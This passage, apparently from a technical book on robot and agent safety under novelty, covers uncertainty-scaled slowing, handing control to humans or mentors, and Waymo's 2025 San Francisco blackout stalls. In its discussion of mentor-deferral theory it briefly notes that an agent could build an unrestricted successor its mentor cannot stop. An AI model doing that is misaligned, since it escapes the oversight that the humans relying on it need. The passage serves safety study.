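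A false alarm wastes less time if the robot slows down than if it halts. Suppose somebody hangs a poster in a corridor, and the robot slows from 1.5 to 1 metre per second for the next 10 metres. It loses about 3 seconds, whereas it would have lost 120 by halting until a person arrived two minutes later. A designer can therefore let the robot start slowing at novelty scores far too low to justify a halt.

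### Speed and stopping distance

Designers usually reduce speed because it determines how far ahead the robot's predictions have to be right. After an obstacle comes into view, the robot travels on for a reaction time t and then brakes with deceleration a. To stop in time from speed v, it needs

vt + v²/2a ≤ D,

where D is the trusted distance, the distance ahead over which its predictions are reliable. Solving for v gives the highest speed it can allow itself:

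v_max = a(√(t² + 2D/a) − t).

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and the dry-floor braking of 2 metres per second squared, the robot can drive at up to about 3.1 metres per second if it can trust its predictions for 4 metres. If it can trust them for only 1.5 metres, the limit is about 1.65 metres per second. At its usual 1.5 metres per second it needs 1.31 metres to stop, so it has to slow down only when the trusted distance falls below that.

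| Trusted distance | Highest speed, dry floor (2 m/s²) | Highest speed, wet floor (0.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3.12 m/s | 1.77 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.65 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.73 m/s | 0.50 m/s |

In this formula, unfamiliar observations reduce D, because the robot can no longer predict what lies ahead, and unfamiliar dynamics reduce a. If a designer adjusts only D, the robot will drive too fast on a wet floor. At 1.65 metres per second, it would need about 3.5 metres to stop there, more than twice the distance over which its predictions are reliable.

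Driving slowly also gives the monitor more time to raise an alarm before a collision. The running-sum monitor in the damp corridor raised its alarm at the eleventh step, by which time a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second has travelled 1.65 metres and one moving at 0.5 metres per second has travelled 0.55. If the slower robot still collides, it has a ninth of the kinetic energy.

### Experience where there is some, a stopping rule where there is none

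The stopping rule can be much too cautious. A planner that must guarantee safety has to assume that any space it hasn't seen may contain an obstacle. *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy, 2015) shows such a planner slowing from 4 metres per second to 1 as it approaches a blind corner, so that it can always stop within the space it sees. A driver familiar with buildings would expect the hallway to continue around the corner and take the turn faster.

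Richter and colleagues replaced the rule with a learned estimate of the collision risk, but kept the rule for places where they had no data. The estimate for a planned action is

risk = (α + c) / (α + β + n).

Here n is the number of similar situations in the training data, weighted by how close they are, and c is the number of those that led to a collision. The values α and β count imaginary data points that stand for what the robot should assume without any experience. They add up to 5, and α is zero if the robot could stop within the free space it sees and positive otherwise.

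Suppose α is 2.5 for a fast turn around a blind corner. In a familiar kind of building, where the number of similar situations, n, is 100 and 2 of them were collisions, the risk is 4.3%, and the robot may well take the turn. In a forest, n falls to about 0.1 and the risk rises to 49%. The robot then slows to a speed from which it can stop, where α is zero. The method needs no novelty threshold, because the imaginary data gain influence as real data become scarce.

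In simulated hallways like those in its training data, the planner drove about 80% faster than the planner with the strict rule and never crashed, once the penalty for collisions was high enough. Another test used 25 maps that joined hallways to forests, with training data from hallways only. The planner reached the goal on every map, while the same planner without the imaginary data did so on 12% of them. In the forest, the planner without that data estimated a 50% collision risk for every action, so slow actions seemed no safer than fast ones and it drove at full speed to save time.

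A remote-controlled car with training data from simulated hallways also crossed a cluttered laboratory in 11.5 seconds, against 23.7 for the strict planner.

The method recognises an unfamiliar place only through four hand-designed measurements, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and the length of the free path ahead. Richter and colleagues assume that a place with different collision risks will also differ in these measurements. A wet hallway violates this assumption because it has the same shape as a dry one, so the car would treat it as familiar and drive fast.

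### Caution as part of the cost

A robot can also slow down because its planner weighs speed against risk and counts uncertainty as risk. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) developed this approach in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* for robots that must learn about collisions by experiencing them, with the aim of keeping the early collisions gentle.

A neural network takes a camera image and a planned sequence of actions and outputs a number f, which is higher when a collision is more likely. The logistic function L turns f into a probability. Kahn and colleagues estimate the uncertainty about f in two ways at once. Bootstrapping trains several copies of the network, each on a random resample of the data. Dropout switches off random units in each copy and repeats the calculation. On familiar images the answers mostly agree, and on unfamiliar ones they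 should spread out. The estimate of the risk adds this spread to the average:

P = L(mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f),

where λ sets how much the uncertainty counts. The planner chooses the action with the lowest total of a task cost, which is high when the robot moves slower than it should, and a collision cost, P × λ_C × v², where λ_C sets the weight of collisions.

Suppose the network's average output is −3 in two corridors and λ is 2. In the familiar corridor the standard deviation is 0.3, so P = L(−2.4), or about 8%. In the unfamiliar one it is 2, so P = L(1), or about 73%. If the task cost is the squared shortfall from 1.5 metres per second, λ_C is 2 and P is the same at every speed, the total cost is lowest at a speed of 1.5/(1 + 2P), which is 1.29 metres per second in the familiar corridor and 0.61 in the unfamiliar one.

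Kahn and colleagues measure the spread before they apply L because L compresses differences between values far from zero. If the copies output −10 and −4, the probabilities would be 0.005% and 1.8%, and the disagreement would almost disappear.

In a simulation with one cylindrical obstacle, a quadrotor that ignored uncertainty learned to fly at close to the desired 0.5 metres per second but collided at high speed while learning. When the cost included uncertainty, its collisions were slower. If λ was too high, the quadrotor took longer to learn the task.

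A slower robot crashes more gently whatever made it slow down, so Kahn and colleagues also tried replacing the uncertainty estimate with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the quadrotor slower at its task without making it safer. A constant of 100 made it safer, but its performance fell substantially. The benefit therefore came from being cautious in some places and not in others.

The tests on real machines were small. A quadrotor that took uncertainty into account had substantially fewer collisions than one that did not, particularly at higher speeds, but took longer to approach its target speed. A remote-controlled car with the uncertainty term had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than one without it, and drove about as fast. Both versions of the car avoided collisions in only about 70% of runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018)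 extended the approach to moving obstacles. Its simulated agent kept farther from pedestrians who behaved in unfamiliar ways.

Kahn and colleagues warn that their method depends on accurate uncertainty estimates. If the estimates are too low, the robot may crash at high speed, and if they are too high, it never speeds up. Disagreement between networks does not reliably reveal novelty, since all the copies can make the same mistake. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, object that ensembles, bootstrapping and dropout may estimate uncertainty badly on inputs very different from the training data, where a robot most needs the estimate.

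Their own robot used a separate novelty detector, an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images and reconstructs unfamiliar ones poorly. When an image was novel, the robot stopped relying on its collision predictor and returned to a safe prior behaviour. In familiar kinds of places it drove 50% faster than a safe baseline. This response to novelty is all-or-nothing, but the robot still drives to the same goal, only more carefully.

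### Switching between a fast and a safe driver

In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared a hand-written rule for slowing down with a policy that had to learn when to slow down. Their simulated car drove on a four-lane highway among 50 others. They trained a fast policy with a reward for speed and a penalty for collisions, and a safe policy with only the penalty. A separate network predicted how close the nearest vehicle would be three steps later, on a scale that rises to 1 at contact.

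After each prediction, the system compares it with what happened and adjusts a margin of error so that, in the long run, the truth exceeds the prediction by more than the margin only about 10% of the time. The margin grows when the predictions start to fail, and that makes it a novelty score. The switching rule is

use the safe policy if predicted closeness + margin ≥ threshold; otherwise use the fast policy.

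With a threshold of 0.6 and a predicted closeness of 0.4, the fast policy would drive at a margin of 0.1, and the safe policy would take over if the margin rose to 0.25. The traffic can look the same in both cases, but the car becomes more cautious because its recent predictions have been worse.

The car's minimum speed was 20 metres per second. Huang and colleagues trained every policy with a top speed of 30 and then raised the top speed to 40 and 50. An episode ended at a collision or after 40 seconds.

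| Policy | Top speed 30 m/s (as in training) | Top speed 40 m/s | Top speed 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 33.6 s at 29.0 m/s | 19.4 s at 35.1 m/s | 13.3 s at 36.0 m/s |
| Switching rule | 38.7 s at 24.2 m/s | 37.8 s at 23.9 m/s | 34.9 s at 25.3 m/s |
| Policy trained with the prediction and the margin | 32.2 s at 29.4 m/s | 25.0 s at 32.1 m/s | 20.1 s at 34.0 m/s |
| Policy trained with the prediction only | 32.7 s at 29.3 m/s | 19.4 s at 34.5 m/s | 20.3 s at 34.1 m/s |

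With a top speed of 50, the fast policy lasted 13.3 seconds on average and the switching rule 34.9. Multiplying average time by average speed gives roughly 480 metres for the fast policy and 880 for the switching rule, so the switching rule also got further, although it drove more slowly. But in conditions it had trained for, the switching car drove 17% slower than the fast one (first column).

The speed range explains part of the result. The car produced the novelty by driving faster than it had in training, so slowing down returned it to speeds on which both policies had been trained. Slowing down in fog or on ice makes the situation easier to handle, but the conditions remain unfamiliar.

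#### The eventually-safe assumption

The guarantee for the long-run error rate depends on how the policy behaves when the margin is high. Huang and colleagues call a policy eventually safe if there are a margin q, a number of steps K and an error rate α_safe, lower than the target rate α, such that

if the margin stays at or above q for K steps, the share of wrong predictions over those steps is at most α_safe.

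Suppose the target is 10%, K is 50 steps and α_safe is 4%. After the delivery robot has driven slowly for 50 steps, at most 2 of its 50 predictions can have been wrong. Huang and colleagues expect the robot to stay within this limit because it can perceive its surroundings more easily at lower speed, and they regard their switching rule as meeting the limit by design.

Whether slowing down improves the delivery robot's predictions depends on the cause of the uncertainty. On a wet floor, driving slowly reduces slip, so the predictions improve. With a smudged lens, the predictions may be as bad at 0.3 metres per second as at 1.5. A designer can test for this before deployment by driving the robot slowly under each kind of fault and counting the errors.

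The assumption is about wrong predictions, not collisions, since a car can correctly predict at every step that it is about to hit the vehicle in front. The method also needs feedback soon after each prediction on whether it was right. A walking robot gets this when its foot lands, but a robot that predicts whether a customer will be home has to wait until it arrives.

#### Why the trained policy did worse

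The policy that received the margin as an input could in principle have learned the switching rule or something better. At a top speed of 50, it lasted 20.1 seconds, compared with 20.3 for the policy without the margin. At 40, the margin helped, and the policy lasted 25.0 seconds with it and 19.4 without.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy never encountered a large margin in training, because all the training situations were familiar by definition. It therefore could not learn what a large margin means, and its reaction to one depended on how the network happened to extrapolate. The hand-written rule doesn't need this experience because an engineer chose the response to a large margin in advance.

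They also added penalties to the reward. One version penalized the agent whenever the margin was large, another when a vehicle was also close, and a third applied both penalties. At a top speed of 50, these versions lasted 13.3, 16.7 and 19.5 seconds. A penalty on the margin has little effect on what the policy learns if the margin hardly varies in training.

Some of the gap may come from different objectives, because the trained policies had the same reward for speed as the fast policy, while the switching rule could use a policy whose only objective was to avoid collisions. The experiment does not exclude this explanation. A fairer comparison would let a learner choose between the same two policies, with the margin as an input.

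Either way, a developer who wants a learned response to novelty has to include unfamiliar situations in training, for instance by varying the speed range. The terminal agents in the previous section similarly improved after practicing on changed versions of their tasks. But this practice covers only the kinds of novelty the developer thought of, so a simple rule has to handle the rest.

#### A walking robot that slows down in steps

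Huang and colleagues also tested graded slowing on a four-legged robot that located itself by camera and tended to lose its position when it moved fast. Ten times a second, the system predicted whether the camera tracking was about to fail. If the prediction plus the margin reached 0.8, it multiplied the robot's speed setting by 0.8, and otherwise by 1.1. The robot therefore slowed down faster than it sped up, taking 8 steps to go from the highest setting in the wider test range (4) to the lowest (0.8) and 17 steps to go back.

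On triangular, rectangular and hexagonal paths, with three runs each, the robot usually ended closer to its starting point than a robot that used the prediction without the margin, but it took slightly longer.

The predictor gave many false alarms, so the researchers added an exception. If the range around the prediction stretched from below 0.2 to above 1.1, as it does for a prediction of 0.6 with a margin of 0.55, the system treated the warning as false and sped the robot up. The exception saved time in their tests, but a novel situation also produces a very wide margin. A robot with this rule would slow down when it was somewhat uncertain and speed up when it was extremely uncertain. If a robot can hurt somebody, its designer should hold the speed constant or reduce it when uncertainty is extreme.

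### Speed scaled by uncertainty since 2025

The simplest recent scheme uses a short table of speeds. In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a neural network on a vehicle classifies the direction of the road ahead. The entropy of its output, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible directions, sets the speed. The vehicle drives at the full requested speed when the entropy is below 2.2, at 90% of that speed from 2.2, at 80% from 2.3, and at 60% from 2.4, where the braking distance is 36% of that at full speed.

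These steps are easy to inspect, but their entropy thresholds are close together. If the network's entropy is 0.3 too low in an unfamiliar place, it comes out as 2.15 instead of 2.45, and the vehicle drives at full speed instead of 60%.

In *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026) abandoned the hand-written rules they had used on a full-sized off-road vehicle. The rules capped speed based on the number of hazards or the distance to them. They were hard to tune and worked poorly in new places. They were also too cautious, because it was difficult to express that a rock beside the vehicle matters less than a rock in front of it. Penalizing uncertainty directly was no better, because uncertainty about the vehicle's position is always large at high speed, even in an open field, where it does no harm.

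The replacement model predicts a spread of possible future positions for each plan. At every step, it carries the existing uncertainty forward through the vehicle's motion and adds new uncertainty, which a neural network estimates from the terrain and the controls. The planner then calculates the cost at a few representative positions in the spread. The uncertainty doesn't raise the cost if all of these positions are in open ground, but if some are against a tree, the cost rises and the planner chooses a slower plan.

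Suppose the delivery robot's sideways position is uncertain by 0.3 metres. In a lobby with 2 metres free on each side, it can keep its speed. At a doorway with 0.15 metres free on each side, some of its possible positions are inside the door frame, so it slows until the range of possible positions fits through the gap. A direct penalty on uncertainty would have slowed it equally in both places.

Gibson and colleagues report that the vehicle drove faster and more safely than with the old rules, over miles of varied terrain and with almost no retuning. However, they say their model really only estimates the noise that remains in familiar conditions. It can slow a vehicle on ground known to be difficult, but its estimate may be too low on a surface missing from its training data. They suggest combining several such models and treating disagreement among them as a sign of novelty, but Richter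 and Roy's objection applies to this approach too.

A learned model of the terrain can also produce slowing that nobody programmed. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes a ground robot that changed its planned speed with the kind of terrain and, when blocked, backed up and tried a different angle. The researchers had to stop testing a simpler vehicle model for comparison because the robot repeatedly turned over and rolled down the hill.

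In *TravSUITE* (2026), a robot predicts a distribution of speeds for each patch of ground, and the operator picks which quantile to use. Suppose the median is 3 metres per second on two patches, but the tenth percentile is 2.8 on familiar gravel and 1.2 on unfamiliar ground. If the operator chooses the tenth percentile, the robot hardly slows on the gravel but slows a lot on the unfamiliar patch.

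The same system adjusts its tolerance for risk as it drives. Above a set speed it gradually becomes more careful, and below another it gradually accepts more risk so that it does not get stuck. This makes sense when the robot is slow because the planner is too timid. If the robot is slow because the ground is unfamiliar, the adjustment can undo the slowdown, and after enough steps the robot may drive onto ground that it first avoided. A novelty alarm should therefore freeze the adjustment until the score falls.

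### When slowing down is not enough

#### A minimum speed

Some machines cannot slow down enough to satisfy the stopping rule. An aeroplane stalls below a certain speed, and the car on the simulated highway could not drop below 20 metres per second. At that speed, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 43 metres to stop. If its predictions are reliable for only 30 metres, it cannot satisfy the rule at any speed it can drive. It then needs another fallback, such as leaving the highway, and must start while that is still possible. Huang and colleagues' switching rule did not prevent every collision either, since its average episode at the highest top speed ended about 5 seconds before the time limit.

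#### Traffic behind

In the earlier example of a motorway in fog, a driver hit a stationary automated car from behind at 22 metres per second. If the automated car keeps moving at 15 metres per second, the same driver can slow to that speed with about 39 metres to spare. If it moves at 5 metres per second, the driver still hits it, at a relative speed of about 11 metres per second.

The car must travel at about 6.7 metres per second or more to avoid being hit from behind. Its stopping rule also sets a maximum speed, which depends on how far ahead the car can trust its predictions. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, this maximum falls below 6.7 metres per second once the car can trust its predictions for less than about 7 metres ahead. No speed then satisfies both limits, so the car should leave the lane before that point.

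#### An estimator that is confidently wrong

Slowing down as uncertainty grows works only if the uncertainty score rises when the robot meets something unfamiliar. Suppose the robot has never met a glass door, and its network detects only the open corridor behind the glass and gives a low uncertainty score. The robot keeps driving at 1.5 metres per second. If a short-range bumper sensor detects the door at 1 metre, the robot covers 0.75 metres before it starts braking and hits the glass at about 1.1 metres per second. With an accurate estimate of the trusted distance, it would have driven at 1.24 metres per second and stopped just in time.

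A lower speed limit everywhere would protect the robot against this, but that is the constant penalty that worked badly for Kahn and colleagues. The robot loses less time if its speed is capped only where a mistake would do great harm, such as near stairs and in the forklift lane, and the cap applies there whatever the score is.

#### Slow driving as a source of novelty

Slow driving can itself keep the novelty score high. Under graded caution, the high score then slows the robot further, and it may slow to a stop on a dry floor. *FreeSpeed* (2026), which makes a trained robot-arm policy work faster without retraining, shows that the way a machine changes speed matters. When the method doubled the arm's speed, its observations stayed close to those at normal speed, while other ways of doubling the speed moved them further from the training data. These measurements concern speeding up, but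 a designer could make the same comparison at half speed before relying on slowing down as a fallback. Training the policy at several speeds would also help.

#### Tasks with no speed to reduce

Slowing down can make an agent fail when its task has a time limit. Suppose a belt carries parcels past a robot arm at 0.25 metres per second, and each parcel stays within reach for 0.8 metres, or 3.2 seconds. If a grasp normally takes 2 seconds, an arm moving at half speed needs 4 and misses the parcel.

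In such tasks, better information may help more than slowing down. *SWEEP-Bench* (2026) tested four robot policies on conveyor belts and found that all four did better when given the belt's speed as an input. Most of the gain remained when a small network estimated the speed from two camera images taken a tenth of a second apart, with an average error of 0.01 metres per second on recordings it had not trained on. The paper also tested belts that accelerated during the task. One policy trained on accelerating belts gained 14 percentage points over its success rate at constant speed, while the version trained only on constant speeds lost 3.

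When a robot policy that follows written instructions is uncertain, *SCALE* (2026) makes it look more broadly and vary its actions more, instead of changing its speed. When the policy is confident, it concentrates on the most likely actions. This improved success rates in simulation and on real robots. Varying actions more is reasonable for an arm over an empty table, where a failed grasp only means trying again, but it is incautious next to a staircase, where a robot could fall.

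The insulin pump has no speed to reduce, but a designer could make it lower the dose as uncertainty grows. A smaller dose protects against low blood sugar but makes high blood sugar more likely, so whether it is safer depends on the wearer's condition at that moment. Slowing down a software agent that types commands makes it safer only if somebody uses the extra time to check them, because a command that deletes the wrong files does the same damage after a pause.

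## Handing control to a human or a more capable agent

The time gained by slowing down is most useful if a competent human or agent uses it. In a takeover, a human or a more capable agent chooses the actions until control returns to the original agent. Some of the fallbacks described earlier end this way. The navigation robot asks for help when it runs out of tries, and a hovering drone waits for its operator.

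A takeover works only if four premises hold:

- Competence: the other party handles this situation better than the nominal policy does.
- Contact: the agent can reach the other party.
- Time and context: the other party can understand the situation and act before harm occurs.
- Availability: the other party is not busy with something else.

A novelty alarm does not show that a helper is available, reachable or able to respond in time. When a delivery robot slides on a wet floor near a stairwell, an operator watching through its camera might recognise the water at once. But the operator may be helping another robot, the wireless network may not reach the stairwell, or the robot may slide over the top stair before anybody answers.

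A human or agent that is stronger overall can still lack the competence to take over. In AEGIS, the larger model succeeded in only about a tenth of the cases where the smaller one failed.

### When to yield

An agent must decide when to ask for help, because always asking wastes the helper's time and never asking leaves the agent to fail alone. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, call this problem learning to yield and request control (YRC). A novice policy and an expert policy control the same body, such as a robot or a video game character, and a coordination policy decides which of them acts at each step.

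The novice has mastered its training tasks without ever interacting with the expert. At test time, the tasks change and the expert becomes available. The coordination policy can use the current state and the novice's internal signals, such as its action probabilities, but not the expert's reasoning. The expert also introduces novelty, because its actions can lead to states the novice would never have reached alone.

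Help has a price. On every step that the expert takes, the reward is

r_t = R(s_t, a_t) − α × R̄,

where R(s_t, a_t) is the ordinary reward, R̄ is the average reward per step that the expert earns when it does the whole task, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. With α = 1, an agent that leaves everything to the expert ends up with about zero.

Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, so R̄ is 0.1. The novice earns 4 alone, but would earn 9 if the expert took over for the 20 hardest steps. The net scores are then as follows.

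| Who acts | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Expert only | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Expert for the 20 hardest steps | 8.8 | 8 | 7.2 |

When the penalty for using the expert is small, it hardly matters which steps the expert takes. Timing matters more as the penalty grows, so Danesh and colleagues tested every method at six values of the penalty, α, and scored it by the area under the curve of average return against α.

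#### Rehearsing without the expert

Most methods compare a score with a threshold, which must be set before the agent meets the expert or the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues set it by simulating the handover on the training tasks. The real novice, which is good at these tasks, stood in for the expert, and a weaker copy trained on only a few of them stood in for the novice. They kept the threshold that worked best in this simulation.

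The rehearsal needs an estimate of how badly the real novice will do on the new tasks, so that the weakened copy can be made to do about equally badly. Danesh and colleagues call this a minimal assumption, but the estimate is hard to make before the robot has encountered the novelty. They left out several environments in which they could not build a suitable copy.

#### What the comparison found

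The benchmark, YRC-Bench, covers 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Danesh and colleagues trained and tested more than 2,600 coordination policies from 23 methods. Some methods asked for help when the novice's confidence in its action was low. Others used Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns to map familiar states into a small sphere and scores a state by its distance from the centre. The simplest asked for help at random, at a rate chosen in the rehearsal.

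No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. The confidence scores significantly outperformed the novelty detector in 10 environments.

Random asking may succeed because the scores track the need for help only weakly. A threshold on a weak score picks the steps at which to ask little better than chance, and it can also make the agent ask far too often or too seldom if the new tasks shift the score.

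To find what limited the methods, Danesh and colleagues replaced parts of each one with versions that had access to the real expert and the real test tasks. Choosing the threshold with this access improved results little in most environments, so the rehearsal was a reasonable substitute for it. Replacing the threshold rule with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning on the test tasks improved results substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. The weakness is therefore mostly in the rule itself, because a single cut-off on a single number cannot capture when help is worth requesting.

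In 15 environments, those networks also did better with the raw observations than with only the novice's internal signals. Danesh and colleagues infer that a policy that has only learned to perform tasks alone doesn't develop useful, easily read uncertainty signals.

The result is a reason not to let a novelty alarm trigger a request for help directly. The evidence is limited, because the benchmark tested only one kind of novelty detector, on observations and internal signals. Danesh and colleagues suggest that confidence scores suffice mainly where the change affects the agent's behaviour more than the appearance of its surroundings.

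The benchmark also doesn't test three of the four premises. Its experts were programs, either policies trained on the test tasks or hand-written rules, so they were competent by construction. They were always available and answered instantly, and the penalty for asking never changed.

### Deferring to a mentor in theory

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, prove a version of the guarantee that an agent will ask before it does something terrible, without asking forever. Their proof is for an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer program could describe, gives shorter descriptions more weight, and updates the weights as it gains experience. One or more mentors, human or AI, can act in its place.

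The handcuffs are a mismatch between the rewards the agent receives and those it considers possible. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward could be as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying a new scheme.

At each step, the agent computes V, its expected future reward, with near rewards counting more than distant ones. If V is −1 or lower, a mentor takes the step. Let p be the probability that the agent assigns to receiving −L from now on. Since all other outcomes are worth at most 1,

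V ≤ 1 − (L + 1)p,

so the mentor takes over whenever p is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a doubt of 1 in 500 is enough.

The agent's doubt grows in new situations because the agent considers a wide range of possible environments. In one of them, everything goes well until a robot's wheel first leaves the top stair, after which every reward is −L. As long as no wheel has left the stair, this environment fits the agent's experience exactly as well as the true one does, so experience cannot rule it out. Such an environment keeps more weight when the event is simpler to describe.

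#### The safety guarantee and its price

Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can determine whether an event E has happened. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant, then the agent never brings about E until a mentor has done so. If the mentors never drive off the stairs, neither does the agent. Even after a mentor has triggered the event once, the agent leaves further occurrences to the mentors until there have been enough of them, and a larger L raises that number.

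They also bound the number of steps on which low expected reward makes the agent defer. Over its whole lifetime, the expected number is at most

(L / (1 − γ)) × ln(1/w),

where γ is the discount factor that makes near rewards count more, and w is the weight that the agent initially gave to the true environment. The total is finite, so the agent cannot go on deferring at a constant rate.

The bound can still be large. For a robot that makes 10 decisions a second, with L = 999, γ = 0.99 and a true environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, it is about 69 million steps, or 80 days of a mentor's time. To guard against events whose descriptions are 10 bits longer, L has to be about 1,000 times as large, which raises the bound to more than 200 years. These are upper limits, and a real agent might defer far less.

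The agent also hands over control at random times to learn from its mentors. At step t, it starts a handover with probability t^(−1/3), and each handover lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. The share of steps the mentors control falls towards zero, but with the robot's figures it is still about a quarter after a billion steps, or a little over three years. These handovers let the agent learn to do about as well as its best mentor on almost all steps.

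#### Related results

The design simplifies an agent that Cohen and Hutter proposed in 2020. According to Ebtekar and Cohen, the older agent was pessimistic over a set of world models instead of an extended reward range, and had a more complicated rule for querying its mentor. Its analysis, they add, gave a looser safety bound and no rate at which the agent would catch up with the mentor.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how rarely an agent can ask a mentor for help when some mistakes are irreparable. They prove that in general an agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn, both the rate of asking and the agent's shortfall in safety relative to the mentor approach zero over time.

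A mentor for the Golden Handcuffs agent only has to know one safe action in each situation. A 2018 approach required more of the human, who had to recognise and block every catastrophic action until a trained AI overseer could take over.

#### What the theory assumes

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is not computable, so engineers could only approximate it. It treats good and bad novelty alike, which stops it from reaching outcomes that its mentors never reach, including good ones that require more than human skill. An agent could also build a successor without these restrictions, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

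The mentors are assumed to be safe and to be available at every step when the agent calls them. Ebtekar and Cohen note that safety may be difficult because each mentor inherits the situation that other policies have created. For example, a mentor who takes over a robot already sliding towards the stairs may have no safe action left. Human supervisors often can't be available that consistently.

### How quickly a person can take over

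Research on automated driving has measured takeover time, the interval between a car's request that the driver take control and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found an average of around 3 seconds, with large differences between studies. Drivers reacted faster in urgent situations, after some practice, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They reacted more slowly if they were holding a device or looking away from the road.

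At 30 metres per second, a car covers 90 metres if the driver takes 3 seconds to resume control. Designers also have to allow for slow drivers, and the car covers 240 metres if the driver needs 8 seconds. A driver who has started to steer may not yet understand the situation. For example, somebody who looks up from a phone and swerves may not have checked the next lane.

The delivery robot on the wet floor near the stairs has only half a second to start braking, which is too little time for a remote operator to assess the situation. The machine therefore usually responds first with something it can do alone, such as braking or hovering, and a person then takes over. That first response needs to stay safe until the person is in control.

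Novelty can also limit what the human operator knows. A smudged lens that confuses the policy obscures the remote operator's view as well. An operator who takes over mid-task has to find out what the robot was doing and whether the floor is wet, and the policy's record of the last few seconds may be the best evidence available.

Human attention is also scarce, so *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the supervisor specify how often the robot may ask for help. The algorithm sets its thresholds to meet that limit, using scores from states the robot has already visited. It requests help when a state is very novel or when the robot seems likely to fail its task. In a test, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing another task that required concentration. Both the people and the robots did better than with the next best method.

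Such a budget controls the average number of requests. If a wet floor stops all three robots at once, the scores from earlier, drier days no longer predict how often the robots will ask, and the supervisor gets three requests at the same time. Something similar happened to a fleet of several hundred cars in San Francisco.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), nearly a third of the utility PG&E's local customers. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

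#### A question to a remote assistant

Waymo's cars treat a traffic light that is out as a four-way stop. In some cases, the car also asks a remote assistant, who does not drive it, to confirm that it should go. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the assistant can signal the safest action, and the car then typically proceeds by itself.

Requesting confirmation is a weaker arrangement than a takeover, but it depends on the same premises. The car waits until it gets an answer. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution during early deployment, according to its blog post about the blackout, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

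#### The afternoon and evening

Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the taxi service. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m., the company began recalling some cars to the depot because its own buildings had lost power.

At about 5 p.m., the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers began to take longer. Some cars stood still at dark intersections while they waited for answers, which added to the traffic jams.

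At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck headed to a fire. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle story, describes five such texts in three hours. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to pull over or return to the depot in groups. At 8:24 p.m., Mawakana replied that all the locations were clear. Service resumed the next day except where the power was still out.

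#### Counting the stops

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that, by the regulator's definition, they could not leave without outside help, but in over 96% of them the car drove on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

Waymo's robotaxis made more than 1,500 stops during the blackout, an average of nearly two for each of the 829 cars. Some accounts mistakenly give this figure as the number of stalled robotaxis. Waymo first withheld the figure as confidential, then disclosed it in January.

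The stops did the most harm when they delayed emergency services. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that a dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's first-responder hotline. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

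Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and first responders moved two more by hand. A deputy fire chief told a city hearing that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled car even when firefighters reach them.

#### Which premise failed

The cars crossed thousands of dark traffic signals, so they could already handle most of the situations they asked for help with. Each car was also designed for the situation it faced. The number of cars asking at once was unfamiliar, and it left too few people available to answer.

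Before Waymo published its explanation, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, wrote that the network might have failed or that the cars might have rejected the advice they received. He also suspected that the industry handles surges badly. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would explain. Robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so the order in which the assistants helped them mattered, since answering the car at the back of a queue achieves nothing while the one at the front is still waiting.

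Waymo's explanation confirms the surge but gives no details of how it sorted the requests.

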